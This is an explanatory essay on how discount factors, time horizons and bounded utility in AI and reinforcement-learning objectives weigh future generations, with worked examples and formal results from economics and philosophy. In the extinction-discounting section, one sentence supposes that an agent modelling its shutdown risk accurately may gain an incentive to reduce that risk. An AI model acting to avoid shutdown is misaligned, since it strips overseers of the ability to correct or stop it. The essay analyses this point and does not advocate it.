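# Discounting, Finite Horizons and Bounded Utility in AI Objectives: What They Imply for Future Generations

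## What an AI objective says about time and numbers of people

Engineers build discounting, finite horizons and bounded utility into the objectives of AI systems, and each affects how a system weighs consequences that come late or reach many people. Discounting gives later outcomes less weight than earlier ones. A finite horizon sets a date after which nothing counts. A bounded utility function caps the score an outcome can receive. Discounting keeps endless sums finite, a horizon keeps planning manageable, and a cap stops tiny chances of enormous gains from dominating every decision, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. All three also determine how much future people count and how much their number matters. Economists and philosophers have argued about those questions for about a century, mostly in work on saving, climate policy and the ethics of population.

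### Rewards, policies and utility

These features are easiest to see in reinforcement learning, a family of methods for training systems that make one decision after another. The standard picture, as Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets it out, has an agent (a robot, say, or a program) and an environment, which is everything the agent interacts with. At each time step the agent acts and the environment sends back a new observation. The agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations so far into its next action. A reward function gives a number, the reward, to each action in each situation: +1 when a warehouse robot delivers a parcel, perhaps, and −50 when it hits someone. The agent's goal is to find the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards:

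V = E[ R(0) + R(1) + R(2) + … + R(T) ]

The E stands for expectation, which here means the average total reward across all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A policy with an even chance of a total reward of 10 or 0 has an expected total reward of 5. T is the last time step, so even this basic formula contains an end date.

Murphy treats the goal as an instance of an older principle, the maximisation of expected utility. A utility function assigns a number to a whole outcome rather than to a single step. The case for using one rests on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about preferences between gambles. The theorem requires that a person can compare any two gambles and that their preferences never run in a circle. It also requires that mixing both gambles with the same third one never changes which is preferred, and that for any outcome ranked between a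 better and a worse one, some gamble between those two is equally good. If these conditions hold, there is a utility function that always gives the preferred gamble the higher expected utility. Utility in this sense represents a ranking rather than a feeling, and only its zero point and unit are arbitrary.

### One formula with three settings

Most reward functions don't mention anyone's wellbeing. The warehouse robot's counts parcels and collisions, and people matter to it only so far as they affect those. For an objective that does track how people fare, economists have a standard form, which the philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, writes as a sum over times and over people of weight times wellbeing. Add an end date and a curve, and it covers every objective of interest here:

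U = E[ f( Σₜ D(t) × Σᵢ w(i, t) ) ], with t running from 0 to T

Here w(i, t) is the wellbeing of person i at time t, where zero means a life that is neither good nor bad to live. The inner sum runs over everyone alive at time t. The designer chooses the other three settings.

- D(t) is the weight on time t. With a constant discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, it equals γᵗ, so it shrinks by the same proportion at every step. If γ is exactly 1, all times weigh the same.
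- T is where the sum stops. It can be a fixed date, or infinity.
- f is a curve that the total passes through. A straight line changes nothing. A bounded curve climbs at first and then flattens out below a ceiling.

The formula also makes contested assumptions about matters other than time. Greaves points out that it adds up a person's good and bad moments without regard to their order or pattern. It also gives a unit of wellbeing the same weight whether it goes to someone who is badly off or someone who is thriving. Prioritarians reject this because they give extra weight to the worse off. Greaves regards this dispute as largely separate from the one about discounting.

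### Discounting money and discounting wellbeing

The discount rate is the percentage by which an outcome's weight falls per year of delay. People who argue about it are often talking about different things, and it matters a great deal whether the outcome is a quantity of goods or of wellbeing.

There are two good reasons to discount goods that have nothing to do with caring less about the future. One is that future people may be richer. If incomes grow at 2% a year they double in about 35 years, and on one common assumption an extra dollar does half as much for someone twice as rich. So a planner who cares equally about both generations would still count a dollar of benefit in 35 years as worth about 50 cents. (This flattening happens inside w, one person at a time, and is a separate matter from the curve f.)

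The other reason is that capital earns a return. A hundred dollars invested at 5% grows to about $1,147 in 50 years, so a project that costs $100 now and returns $1,000 in 50 years does worse than leaving the money invested. Greaves notes that this comparison shows only that another investment would be better, and the project might still be better than spending the money today.

Neither reason applies to wellbeing itself, which can't be invested to earn a return. A planner who gives wellbeing less weight just because it comes later has what economists call pure time preference. If two equally well-off people have equally bad headaches, one in 2030 and one in 2130, a positive rate of pure time preference makes the later headache matter less. Theorists disagree about whether that rate should be zero. The Ramsey formula, which economists use to set discount rates on consumption, adds it to a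 separate term for rising incomes.

What γ means in an AI objective therefore depends on what the reward measures. If a trading program's reward is profit in dollars, a γ below 1 may reflect only the interest the money could earn. If the reward measures how well people's lives go, the same γ is pure time preference. The chance that later people never exist does not justify this discounting in the formula above, because the expectation E already accounts for that chance.

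### Counting people

Adding up everyone's wellbeing seems uncontroversial when the population is fixed. But when two futures contain different numbers of people, Greaves notes, comparing them by this sum means accepting the total view, one of several competing population axiologies (theories that rank outcomes in which different numbers of people exist). In *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, Greaves and Ord give a formula for each of the main axiologies and two example populations, one of four people with wellbeing of 50 each and one of sixteen people with 25 each. In the table, n is the number of people who ever live and a is their average lifetime wellbeing. Scores can be compared within a row but not between rows.

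| View | Formula | 4 people at 50 | 16 people at 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | V = n × a | 200 | 400 |
| Average | V = a | 50 | 25 |
| Critical-level | V = n × (a − c), here with c = 20 | 120 | 80 |
| Variable-value | V = a × g(n), here with g(n) = n/(n + 4) | 25 | 20 |

On a critical-level view, an extra life improves the world only if its wellbeing is above some level c. On a variable-value view, each extra life adds less as the population grows, because g levels off below a ceiling. Under either view, the ranking also depends on the choice of c or g. Lowering c to 10 ranks the larger population higher, by 240 to 160. Changing g to n/(n + 20) also ranks it higher, by about 11 to 8.

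The differences between the total and average views become enormous at the scale of humanity's future. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2024) imagine ten billion existing people, all with wellbeing 1. One option raises all of them to 2. The other leaves them at 1 and creates new people at 1.5. On the total view, creating people is better once there are more than about 6.7 billion of them, and its advantage keeps growing with the number. On the average view, raising the existing people is always better, because it brings the average to 2, while adding people at 1.5 can't lift the average above 1.5.

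The best-known objection to the total view is that it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, which Derek Parfit set out in 1984. This is the claim that for any population of people with excellent lives, some far larger population would be better even though every life in it is barely worth living. For example, ten billion people at welfare level 100 have a total welfare of one trillion, so two trillion people at level 1 would be better because their total is two trillion.

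Many philosophers find that unacceptable, but the ways of avoiding it have problems of their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* describes several. On the average view, a world with one person in constant torture is worse than a world with millions of people whose torture is very slightly milder. On critical-level views with a positive c, adding a person whose life is worth living can make the world worse. At least one variable-value view implies that adding some tormented lives can be better than adding some number of good ones. In 2021, 29 philosophers and economists, including Zuber, Venkatesh, Greaves, Ord and Tarsney, argued in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* that a theory isn't inadequate merely because it implies the conclusion. They took no position on whether the conclusion is true.

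### The same two futures under different settings

To see how much the three settings matter, suppose an AI system has to choose between two plans, Near and Far. Near is certain to lead to ten million extra people 50 years from now. Far has a 50% chance of leading to 100 million extra people 300 years from now, and otherwise leads to none. Each person adds one unit of wellbeing, all of it at the date given. The scores below are in millions, except in the last row, where the curve turns the total x (in millions) into a number between 0 and 1.

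| Setting | Near | Far | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting, no end date, no curve | 10 | 50 | Far |
| Discount rate of 1% a year | 6.05 | 2.45 | Near |
| End date after 100 years | 10 | 0 | Near |
| Bounded curve, f(x) = x/(x + 10) | 0.50 | 0.45 | Near |

Each change alone reverses the ranking, and none has to be extreme. The two plans tie at a discount rate of about 0.64% a year, so a rate of 0.5% favors Far and a rate of 1% favors Near, though a designer would probably consider the difference between those rates minor. Any end date between the two populations also favors Near, whether it falls after 60 years or after 290.

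The curve works differently, because it reverses the ranking only because Far might fail. If Far were certain to succeed, it would score 0.91 and win easily. A curve that always rises, however gently, can't change the order of two certain futures, since the larger total still gets the higher score. But with the curve, Far needs a chance of success above 55% to be the better plan, compared with 10% without it.

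Setting γ to 0.99 has the same effect on an AI's objective whether the designer meant to express an opinion about the year 2300 or only wanted a sum to converge. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) starts from the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions and adds one about time: putting the same step in front of two futures shrinks the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ. It proves that preferences meet all five conditions if and only if some reward function and discount factor represent them. In this account, the discount factor is as much a part of the ranking as the rewards are, so changing it gives the agent different preferences even if every reward stays the same.

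Bowling and colleagues also consider the case in which a designer holds the preferences and a separate agent does the learning. In their version, the designer gives the agent a single reward at each step with the discount already applied, so the agent can't tell a small benefit from a large one that the discount has shrunk. The agent also doesn't receive the designer's reasons for choosing γ. With yearly steps and γ at 0.99, the objective ranks Near above Far, though a trained system may not end up pursuing the objective it was trained on.

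## The discount factor in reinforcement learning

An agent that adds up its rewards without an end date can reach an infinite total, and then it can't compare its plans. Earning 1 at every step forever and earning 2 at every step forever both come to infinity. The usual remedy is to multiply each reward by the discount factor γ once for every step of delay. The sum that results, the discounted return, is

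G(t) = R(t+1) + γR(t+2) + γ²R(t+3) + …

If the reward is R at every step and γ is below 1, this sum equals R/(1−γ). *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives an example in which a reward of 1 and a γ of 0.9 produce a return of 10. With the same reward, the return is 100 when γ is 0.99 and 1,000 when γ is 0.999.

The quantity 1/(1−γ), called the effective horizon, is roughly the number of steps over which rewards carry substantial weight. Rewards beyond it still count. When γ is 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps. The first 100 steps carry about 63% of the total weight, and the first 459 carry 99%.

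### The Bellman equation

No program can add up an endless future term by term, so most methods use a shortcut: the return from now on equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next step on. Let V(s), the value of a state s, be the largest expected discounted return the agent can get from there. Then

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Here r(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s, and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that this action leads to state s′. The sum runs over all possible next states. This equation is called the Bellman equation. An agent that knows V only has to look one step ahead, because V(s′) already includes all later rewards, discounted.

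To find V, a program can start with any guess, put it into the right-hand side, use the result as its next guess and repeat. Because γ multiplies the old guess, each pass shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size. Mathematicians call this a contraction, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists it alongside finite returns as a mathematical advantage of discounting. Cutting the error by a factor of 100 takes at most 44 passes with γ at 0.9, 459 at 0.99 and 4,603 at 0.999, but with γ at 1 the error is no longer guaranteed to shrink.

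### Noise, limited data and random endings

Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, describe further reasons for a γ below 1, including lower variance. A learning agent usually judges an action by the rewards that followed it, and the later a reward comes, the more it depends on luck and on other actions taken in the meantime. Suppose each reward has an independent random error with a variance of 1. The discounted return then has a variance of 1/(1−γ²), which is about 5 with γ at 0.9, 50 at 0.99 and 500 at 0.999. A low γ makes the estimates steadier but also biases them, because they leave out late consequences.

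A low γ also acts as a regularizer, keeping an agent from fitting its behavior too closely to limited data. An agent that has seen little of its environment can predict the next few steps much better than the next few thousand, so its long-term plans may be based mostly on prediction errors.

In all these cases γ is a setting of the learning method. The designer may care about every reward equally and lower γ only to make learning easier. Dewanto and Gallagher call this artificial discounting. In their experiments, lowering γ sped up learning but led to policies that collected less reward in the long run.

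γ can also describe the task itself. If a process has a 1% chance of ending at every step, the probability that it is still running after t steps is 0.99ᵗ. Its expected total undiscounted reward therefore equals the discounted return with γ = 0.99. The ending might be an engine failure, a death or someone switching a robot off. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that a constant γ may be inaccurate when the chance of ending depends on what the agent does. For example, a robot that drives carefully breaks down less often than one that doesn't, so a single γ can't represent both.

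### From steps to years

Suppose γ is 0.99 and each step is one year, so an outcome loses 1% of its weight for every year of delay. An objective that counts lives then weights them as follows.

| Years from now | Weight of one life | Lives then that equal one life now |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.366 | 2.7 |
| 500 | 0.0066 | 152 |
| 1,000 | 0.000043 | 23,164 |

An agent with this objective would save one person today rather than 23,000 people in a thousand years, even if it were certain of both outcomes. If the population stays constant, all the people who live more than 500 years from now together get less than 1% of the total weight, however long humanity lasts.

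These figures depend on the length of a step, because γ applies once per step. If an agent makes n decisions a year, the yearly discount rate is 1 − γⁿ. To get a yearly rate of d, the designer has to set γ to (1 − d)^(1/n).

| Length of a step | Effective horizon with γ at 0.99 | Weight lost in a year with γ at 0.99 | γ needed for 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 100 years | 1% | 0.99 |
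| One month | about 8 years | 11.4% | 0.99916 |
| One day | 100 days | 97.4% | 0.9999725 |
| One second | 100 seconds | practically all | 0.99999999968 |

An agent that makes one decision per second with a γ of 0.99 gives a reward 69 seconds away half the weight of an immediate one. A reward an hour away gets a weight of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. Discounting at 1% a year would require a γ so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic, which is common in machine learning, would round it to exactly 1.

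Small changes in the discount factor γ also matter more than they seem to. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant endless stream of rewards by more than 10%. The same change lengthens the effective horizon from 100 steps to 111.

### A poor loop nearby and a better one further off

*Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Schneckenreither, 2020) gives an example in which γ can determine an agent's choice. The agent repeatedly chooses between two round trips. The printer loop takes 5 steps and gives a reward of 5 at the end, while the mail loop takes 10 steps and gives a reward of 20 at the end. (The paper's text gives the larger reward as 10, but its averages and its threshold for γ are correct only if it is 20.) The mail loop therefore earns an average of 2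 per step, twice as much as the printer loop.

If the agent repeats the same loop forever, the discounted returns are

Printer loop: 5γ⁴ / (1 − γ⁵)
Mail loop: 20γ⁹ / (1 − γ¹⁰)

The printer loop has the higher discounted return when γ is below about 0.803. Because 1 − γ¹⁰ equals (1 − γ⁵)(1 + γ⁵), the comparison reduces to whether 1 + γ⁵ is greater than 4γ⁵, which holds when γ⁵ is below 1/3. With γ at 0.75, the printer loop's return is 2.07 and the mail loop's is 1.59. With γ at 0.9, the printer loop's return is 8.0 and the mail loop's is 11.9.

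Schneckenreither notes that almost all studies set γ very close to 1, often at 0.99, which is easily high enough for the agent to choose the richer loop here. But the threshold rises as the loops get longer. If the loops take 110 and 220 steps and their average rewards per step stay at 1 and 2, an agent with γ at 0.99 chooses the poorer loop again. If each step is a year, this agent prefers a project that yields a reward every 110 years to one that yields twice as much per year on average, but only every 220 years.

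David Blackwell proved in 1962 that any problem with a finite number of states and actions has some γ above which the best policy stops changing. A designer who knew that threshold could discount safely, but no single γ below 1 is high enough for every problem. Another option is to maximize the average reward per step, which needs no γ.

### Why the discount need not be constant

Using the same γ at every step is an assumption too. Bowling and colleagues derive a constant γ by requiring that a shared first step always shrink the strength of a preference by the same factor. Pitis asks what follows from rationality conditions that don't include this requirement.

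The things to be ranked in this account are prospects, each made up of a starting state and a policy to follow from there. Four of Pitis's seven axioms are the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, and the other three concern time:

- If two policies would produce exactly the same behavior from a given state, they are equally good there.
- The agent ranks its future policies the same way just before it takes an action and just after, while the result of the action is still unknown.
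- Following policy A for n steps and then switching to policy B gets closer and closer in value to following A forever as n grows.

Pitis proves that preferences of this kind fit the equation

U(s, a, Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × E[ U(s′, Π) ]

where Π is the policy the agent follows after action a. This looks like the Bellman equation, except that the discount Γ depends on the state and the action. The reason is fairly simple. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities are fixed except for their zero point and unit. If the ranking of future policies is the same before and after an action, the two utility scales can differ only by a shift and a stretch. R is the shift and Γ is the stretch, and nothing in the axioms requires the same stretch for every action.

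Γ can be greater than 1 at some steps, as long as the weights shrink in the long run. Earlier work by the economists Meyer and Epstein reached a similar equation but ruled out values above 1. They assumed that every conceivable sequence of events, even one that repeats the same step forever, has a utility within fixed bounds. Pitis thinks this assumption is too strong, since a chess program doesn't need to evaluate a game in which someone plays the same opening move again and again.

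To show that a constant discount factor γ can fail, Pitis imagines an agent walking forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. The high path has a utility of 50, the middle path 0 and the low path 100. The agent can jump down a level but can't climb back up. Given plausible utilities for the routes that involve jumping, no constant γ reproduces all the agent's preferences. With γ at 0.9, rewards that fit the best policy give the high path a utility of −30 and the middle path −20, so the middle path wrongly ranks above the high one.

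A constant γ does better if only the best policy matters. Pitis also proves that for any γ from 0 up to 1, there is a reward function that makes the same policy optimal. This function sets the reward for each action to its full long-run utility minus γ times the expected utility of the next state. At γ = 0 the reward is the full long-run utility, so an agent that looks only one step ahead acts as well as a farsighted one. A low γ therefore doesn't by itself mean that an agent neglects future generations, because the reward may already include their wellbeing. The proof also implies that nobody can work out an agent's γ just by watching it behave optimally. For policies that fall short of the best, however, the discounted values can differ from the original utilities, as they do in the cliff example, and real agents rarely find the best policy.

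### Discounting for the risk of extinction

The probability of survival is a natural example of a weight that depends on what an agent does. Some economists who reject pure time preference still discount future wellbeing because later generations may never exist. *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?* (Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern, 2018) traces the idea to Henry Sidgwick and Frank Ramsey, and identifies a 1967 paper by James Mirrlees as the first clear statement of the rule. The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change, used a rate of 0.1% a year to account for this possibility. At that rate, a life 1,000 years away has a weight of 0.37, compared with 0.00004 at 1%.

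*Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting* (Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern, 2020) derives its discount rule from a thought experiment. An impartial planner chooses a policy and then becomes one of the people affected, at random. Everyone can have the same chance of being picked only if the population is finite, because equal chances for infinitely many people can't add up to 1. With endless generations, the planner instead gives everyone the same chance on the condition that their generation comes to exist. Each generation's total wellbeing is then weighted by σ(t), the probability that humanity survives until time t.

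This works only if the sum of σ(t) times the size of each generation is finite. The sum is finite for a steady population with a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction, but not for a population with the same risk that grows by 1% a year forever, because it grows faster than the chance of survival falls. The derivation also assumes upper and lower limits on how well any one life can go.

The rule treats the risk of extinction as independent of what people do. In 2018 Chichilnisky and colleagues described extinction as "perhaps partly subject to human influence", but their 2020 version assumes that human action has a negligible effect on the risk. It covers asteroids, supervolcanoes and the aging sun but excludes hazards from "foolish policy". This simplification might be reasonable for a planner comparing carbon taxes, but it would be a serious mistake for an AI system able to change the risk.

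Suppose humanity's combined wellbeing is one unit a year for as long as humanity survives, and the risk of extinction is 0.1% a year. A system can leave things as they are or choose one of two plans, Boom or Caution. Boom raises wellbeing by 1% and doubles the yearly risk. Caution lowers wellbeing by 1% and halves the risk.

| Plan | Actual expected total | Score with γ fixed at 0.999 | Score with γ at 0.999 and the risk also modeled |
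|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Boom | 505 | 1,010 | 337 |
| Caution | 1,980 | 990 | 660 |

With the risk built into a fixed γ, the system ranks the plans in exactly the wrong order. It accepts Boom because its calculation leaves out the extra danger, and it would reject any safety measure that reduced wellbeing. In the last column, the system predicts extinction correctly but also keeps the old discount, so it counts the risk twice. It then ranks the plans correctly, but it would give up at most 25% of wellbeing to halve the risk, when the actual totals justify giving up as much as 50%.

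The better approach is to drop the discount that stood for extinction and instead include extinction in the system's model of the world, as an event whose probability depends on the system's actions. But if the system could push the yearly risk toward zero fast enough, the expected total would be infinite again. Similarly, an agent that treats its chance of being shut down as a constant sees no benefit in trying to reduce it, but it may see one if it models that chance accurately.

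A constant rate also implies high confidence about the distant future. At a yearly risk of 0.1%, the chance of surviving another 10,000 years is about 1 in 22,000. If the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.001%, that chance is about 45%.

### Does a training discount become a goal?

These calculations concern objectives, and the main objection to applying them to AI systems is that the discount used in training may never become part of the trained system's goals.

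The objection is weak for an explicit planner. The planner computes expected discounted returns each time it makes a decision, so γ is part of the calculation that selects its actions. In the two-loop example, changing γ from 0.75 to 0.9 changes which loop the planner takes, with no retraining.

Training adjusts a neural network so that actions with high discounted returns become more likely, but the trained network may contain nothing that corresponds to γ. Pitis showed that the same optimal policy fits any γ combined with a suitable reward function, so good performance in training doesn't determine how the system would weigh outcomes over much longer periods.

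Most reinforcement learning on language models involves no discounting. Each step is usually a token (a word or piece of a word), and the episode ends when the model produces a special token marking the end of its answer. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all training frameworks set γ to 1. Often the only reward comes at the end, for instance for a correct solution. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) points out that a correct answer of 300,000 tokens then counts as much as one of 300. With γ at 0.9999, the short answer would keep 97% of its reward and the long one almost none.

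Some researchers do use a lower γ, to make models give shorter answers. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems and discounted the reward for a correct answer more heavily the more reasoning tokens the model used. They capped answers at between 786 and 4,096 tokens, depending on the problem set. On a set of grade-school problems, one model's average answer length fell 22%, from 218 tokens to 170, while its accuracy stayed at 91% (the model was Qwen2.5 7B). In a separate test, they found that lowering γ too far could reduce accuracy.

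*GEM* (2025) reports a similar effect in a game where a model guesses a number between 1 and 50 and learns after each guess whether the number is higher or lower. Here the discount applied to turns. Lowering γ led the model to use fewer guesses and moved it toward the best strategy, which is to halve the remaining range each time.

These experiments show that a training discount can leave a lasting habit. Ayoub and colleagues found that another model, Phi-4, also gave answers 33% to 43% shorter on three sets of problems that weren't in its training data. But a habit of brevity is very different from indifference to the future. A plan for the year 3000 doesn't take more tokens to write than a plan for next week, so a discount on tokens doesn't favor one over the other.

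A γ of 1 doesn't show that a model cares equally about all times either. The episode ends with the answer, so the model gets no reward for anything that happens afterwards. Later consequences can affect training only if the grader takes them into account. Suppose graders compare two proposals for storing nuclear waste and prefer the one that protects people 10,000 years from now. The model gets its reward within minutes, but training still favors answers written with those people in mind. In that case, the graders' views about the future matter more than γ.

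A language model's statements about future generations don't reveal the γ used in its training, and they are weak evidence of how it would trade a benefit now against a larger one in 200 years. The model may write that a person's date of birth is morally irrelevant because it was trained on the writing of many philosophers who think so, or because graders liked such answers. The same model could be running a company's purchasing with instructions to minimize costs this quarter.

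## Objectives without a discount factor

Without a discount factor, an agent that runs forever needs another way to compare plans whose total rewards are infinite. The most common choice is the average reward per step over the long run:

r̄ = lim E[ R(1) + R(2) + … + R(m) ] / m, as m grows without end

A reward of 1 at every step averages 1, and a reward of 2 at every step averages 2, so the agent can distinguish them. Every step has equal weight.

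### From discounting to averaging

Multiplying the discounted return of a constant reward R by 1−γ gives back R. In any problem with finitely many states and actions, a policy's discounted return times 1−γ approaches its average reward as γ approaches 1. By Blackwell's theorem, the policy that is best for every γ close enough to 1 also has the highest average reward. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) notes that the discount factors from 0 to 1 fall into a finite number of segments, each with its own best policy. The printer and mail loops example has two such segments.

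The theorem applies only to finite problems. *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams* (Lauwers, 2014) gives an example in which no γ is high enough. If n generations cut a forest lightly, each has a wellbeing of 0.1. The next n generations can then cut at full capacity and have 1 each, after which the forest is gone and everyone has 0. Alternatively, every generation can have 0.25 forever. If discounted scores are scaled so that a constant 0.25 scores 0.25, using up the forest scores about 0.3025 at the best n, which is 79 with γ at 0.99 per generation and 798 with γ at 0.999. Raising γ further only postpones the destruction. Under the average-reward objective, keeping the forest scores 0.25 and using it up scores 0.

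### The case against discounting in continuing tasks

*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) argues that discounting is the wrong objective for agents that run indefinitely and must rely on approximation. The usual definition calls a policy optimal if its discounted value is at least as high as any other policy's in every state. A program that can store a separate action for each state can always find such a policy by choosing the best action in each. But real problems have too many states for that, so the program uses a neural network or another approximation that can represent only some policies.

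Suppose a robot can represent only two policies, A and B. From the loading dock, A has a discounted value of 10 and B has 6. From the far aisle, A has 4 and B has 8. Neither policy is better from both states, so the definition doesn't determine which is best. The designer could take a weighted average over the two states, but A has the higher average if the dock gets 75% of the weight, and B does if the dock gets 25%.

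One natural way to score a policy is to average its discounted value over all states, weighting each state by the share of time the agent spends there in the long run. Policies then rank by their average reward per step, r̄, whatever the discount factor γ. If the starting state is drawn from those long-run shares, the expected reward at every step is r̄, so the discounted value is r̄(1 + γ + γ² + …) = r̄/(1−γ). The discount factor still affects standard algorithms such as Q-learning, because they choose the action with the highest discounted value in each state separately instead of maximizing this average.

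The argument is weaker when a particular starting state matters. Each policy has a single discounted value from today's state, so all policies can be ranked, whether or not the program can represent the best one. Naik and colleagues reply that this overweights the early part of an agent's life. That may be right, but it is an objection to favoring the present, which a designer with a positive rate of pure time preference would not accept.

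Their practical objection is that nobody knows in advance how high γ has to be, because that depends on how long actions take to have consequences. Learning also becomes unstable as γ nears 1. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (Zhang and Ross, 2021) adapts TRPO, a standard training algorithm, to maximize average reward directly. The adapted version did much better than the discounted original on the hardest simulated robot tasks tested.

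### When the two values agree

*General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) compares discounted value with average reward without assuming a finite problem. It allows any sequence of bounded rewards and any discount weights that never increase and have a finite sum. Discounted value here is a weighted average of the rewards still to come. If this value converges as the agent gets older, and the long-run average reward also converges, the two limits are equal.

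Either one may fail to converge. Suppose good ages, with a reward of 1 per year, alternate with bad ages, with a reward of 0.

- If the ages last 1, 2, 3, 4 years and so on, the average settles at 1/2. With a constant γ, the discounted value keeps swinging between nearly 1 and nearly 0, because each age eventually lasts much longer than the effective horizon.
- If each age lasts twice as long as the one before, even the average never settles. It keeps moving between 1/3 and 2/3.

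If an agent's horizon grows at least in proportion to its age, the discounted value converges whenever the average reward does. If the horizon grows at most in proportion to age, the average reward converges whenever the discounted value does. Weights of 1/(k(k+1)) on step k meet both conditions, since at step 100, half of the remaining weight lies in the next 100 steps, and at step 1,000, half lies in the next 1,000.

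Hutter's result concerns the value of a single fixed sequence of rewards, so it doesn't imply that an agent maximizing discounted value also gets the highest average reward. Both limits also describe only what happens in the long run.

### A million years that count for nothing

Suppose plan A gives humanity a wellbeing of 0 per year for a million years and 1 per year forever after, while plan B gives 1 per year from the start. Their averages differ by 0.001 after a billion years and by 0.000001 after a trillion, and in the limit they are equal. An agent that maximizes long-run average reward is therefore indifferent between the two plans. The wellbeing of any finite number of generations, however large, has no effect on this limit.

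Extinction causes a worse problem. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that if a task eventually reaches an end state with no further reward, every policy has an average reward of 0. An agent that maximizes average reward and expects humanity to die out eventually would therefore be indifferent between extinction next year and in a billion years.

One way to break such ties is to add up how far each year's reward falls above or below the long-run average, which gives 0 for plan B and −1,000,000 for plan A. Blackwell's criterion applies this tie-breaker and, where necessary, further ones. If two policies earn the same total, it can favor the one that earns it sooner. Ayoub and colleagues use this property to select the policies with the shortest answers from among those that solve the most problems.

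But a tie-breaker matters only when there is a tie. Suppose plan C gives 0 a year for a million years and then 1.0001 a year forever. C beats B once γ is within about 10⁻¹⁰ of 1, so Blackwell's criterion chooses C. Under this criterion, any permanent improvement, however small, would justify a million years at 0.

### Equal treatment and the Pareto principle

Economists have studied the same difficulty as a question about fairness between generations. In the simplest setting, each generation has one number for its wellbeing, population size is constant and there is no last generation. Two principles look hard to reject:

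- Finite anonymity: swapping the wellbeing levels of two generations, or of any finite number, makes a stream neither better nor worse.
- Strong Pareto: if a stream is better for at least one generation and worse for none, it is better.

Discounting satisfies strong Pareto but not anonymity, and average reward does the reverse. Peter Diamond proved in 1965 that no complete, continuous ranking satisfies both. Continuity roughly means that tiny changes in everyone's wellbeing can't cause a jump in the ranking. In 2003 Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved, without assuming continuity, that no function giving each stream of wellbeing a single number can satisfy both, even if wellbeing has only two levels.

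The reason is that W would need more non-overlapping gaps than the number line can hold. The fractions between 0 and 1 can be listed, so we can assign one to each generation. For any number r between 0 and 1, let x(r) be the stream in which generations with fractions below r have wellbeing 1 and all others have 0. Let y(r) be the same stream with one more generation raised to 1. By strong Pareto, W(y(r)) is greater than W(x(r)), which leaves a gap between them. If s is greater than r, infinitely many generations have 1 in x(s) but 0 in x(r). After at most one swap of two generations in y(r), which doesn't change W, x(s) is therefore better for some generations and worse for none, so W(x(s)) is greater than W(y(r)). The gaps for different values of r therefore never overlap. This is impossible, because each gap would contain a different fraction, and there are more values of r than fractions.

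Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that a complete ranking can satisfy both principles if it doesn't have to come from a function, but his proof relies on the axiom of choice and doesn't identify such a ranking. Luc Lauwers and William Zame later showed that nobody can describe one explicitly, so no programmer could write one into an objective.

The table shows what each result assumes besides finite anonymity. The third column gives how many generations have to gain, with none losing, before the new outcome must rank higher.

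| Result | Wellbeing levels | Who has to gain | Form of the ranking | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond, 1965 | All numbers from 0 to 1 | One generation | Complete and continuous | No |
| Basu and Mitra, 2003 | Any two or more | One generation | One number per stream | No |
| Svensson, 1980 | All numbers from 0 to 1 | One generation | Complete | Yes |
| Lauwers, 2010 | Only 0 and 1 | Infinitely many | Complete and explicit | No |
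| Dubey and Mitra, 2011 | All numbers from 0 to 1 | Every generation | One number per stream | No |
| Dubey and Mitra, 2011 | 1, 2, 3, … | Every generation | One number per stream | Yes |

The last row shows that a weaker Pareto principle can help. In *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, Dubey and Laguzzi (2026) extend this principle to cover improvements for all but finitely many generations. Their function exists exactly when the possible utility levels contain no subset ordered like the integers, which have neither a lowest nor a highest member. A computer stores only finitely many levels, so those levels meet this condition.

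Their function has serious drawbacks, though. When the possible levels are 1, 2, 3 and so on, it ranks streams by how few generations are at level 1, breaking ties by how few are at level 2, then level 3 and upward. It therefore ranks a future with every generation at level 2 above one with a single generation at level 1 and all the rest at level 1,000. And if every generation is at level 2, raising the first thousand to level 3 makes no difference to the ranking.

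### Overtaking

Another response is to keep both principles and accept that some pairs of streams can't be ranked. Hiroshi Atsumi and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker proposed the overtaking criterion in 1965, which ranks one stream above another if its running total is higher at every date after some point. Plan B is better than plan A by this criterion, because its running total stays a million higher forever.

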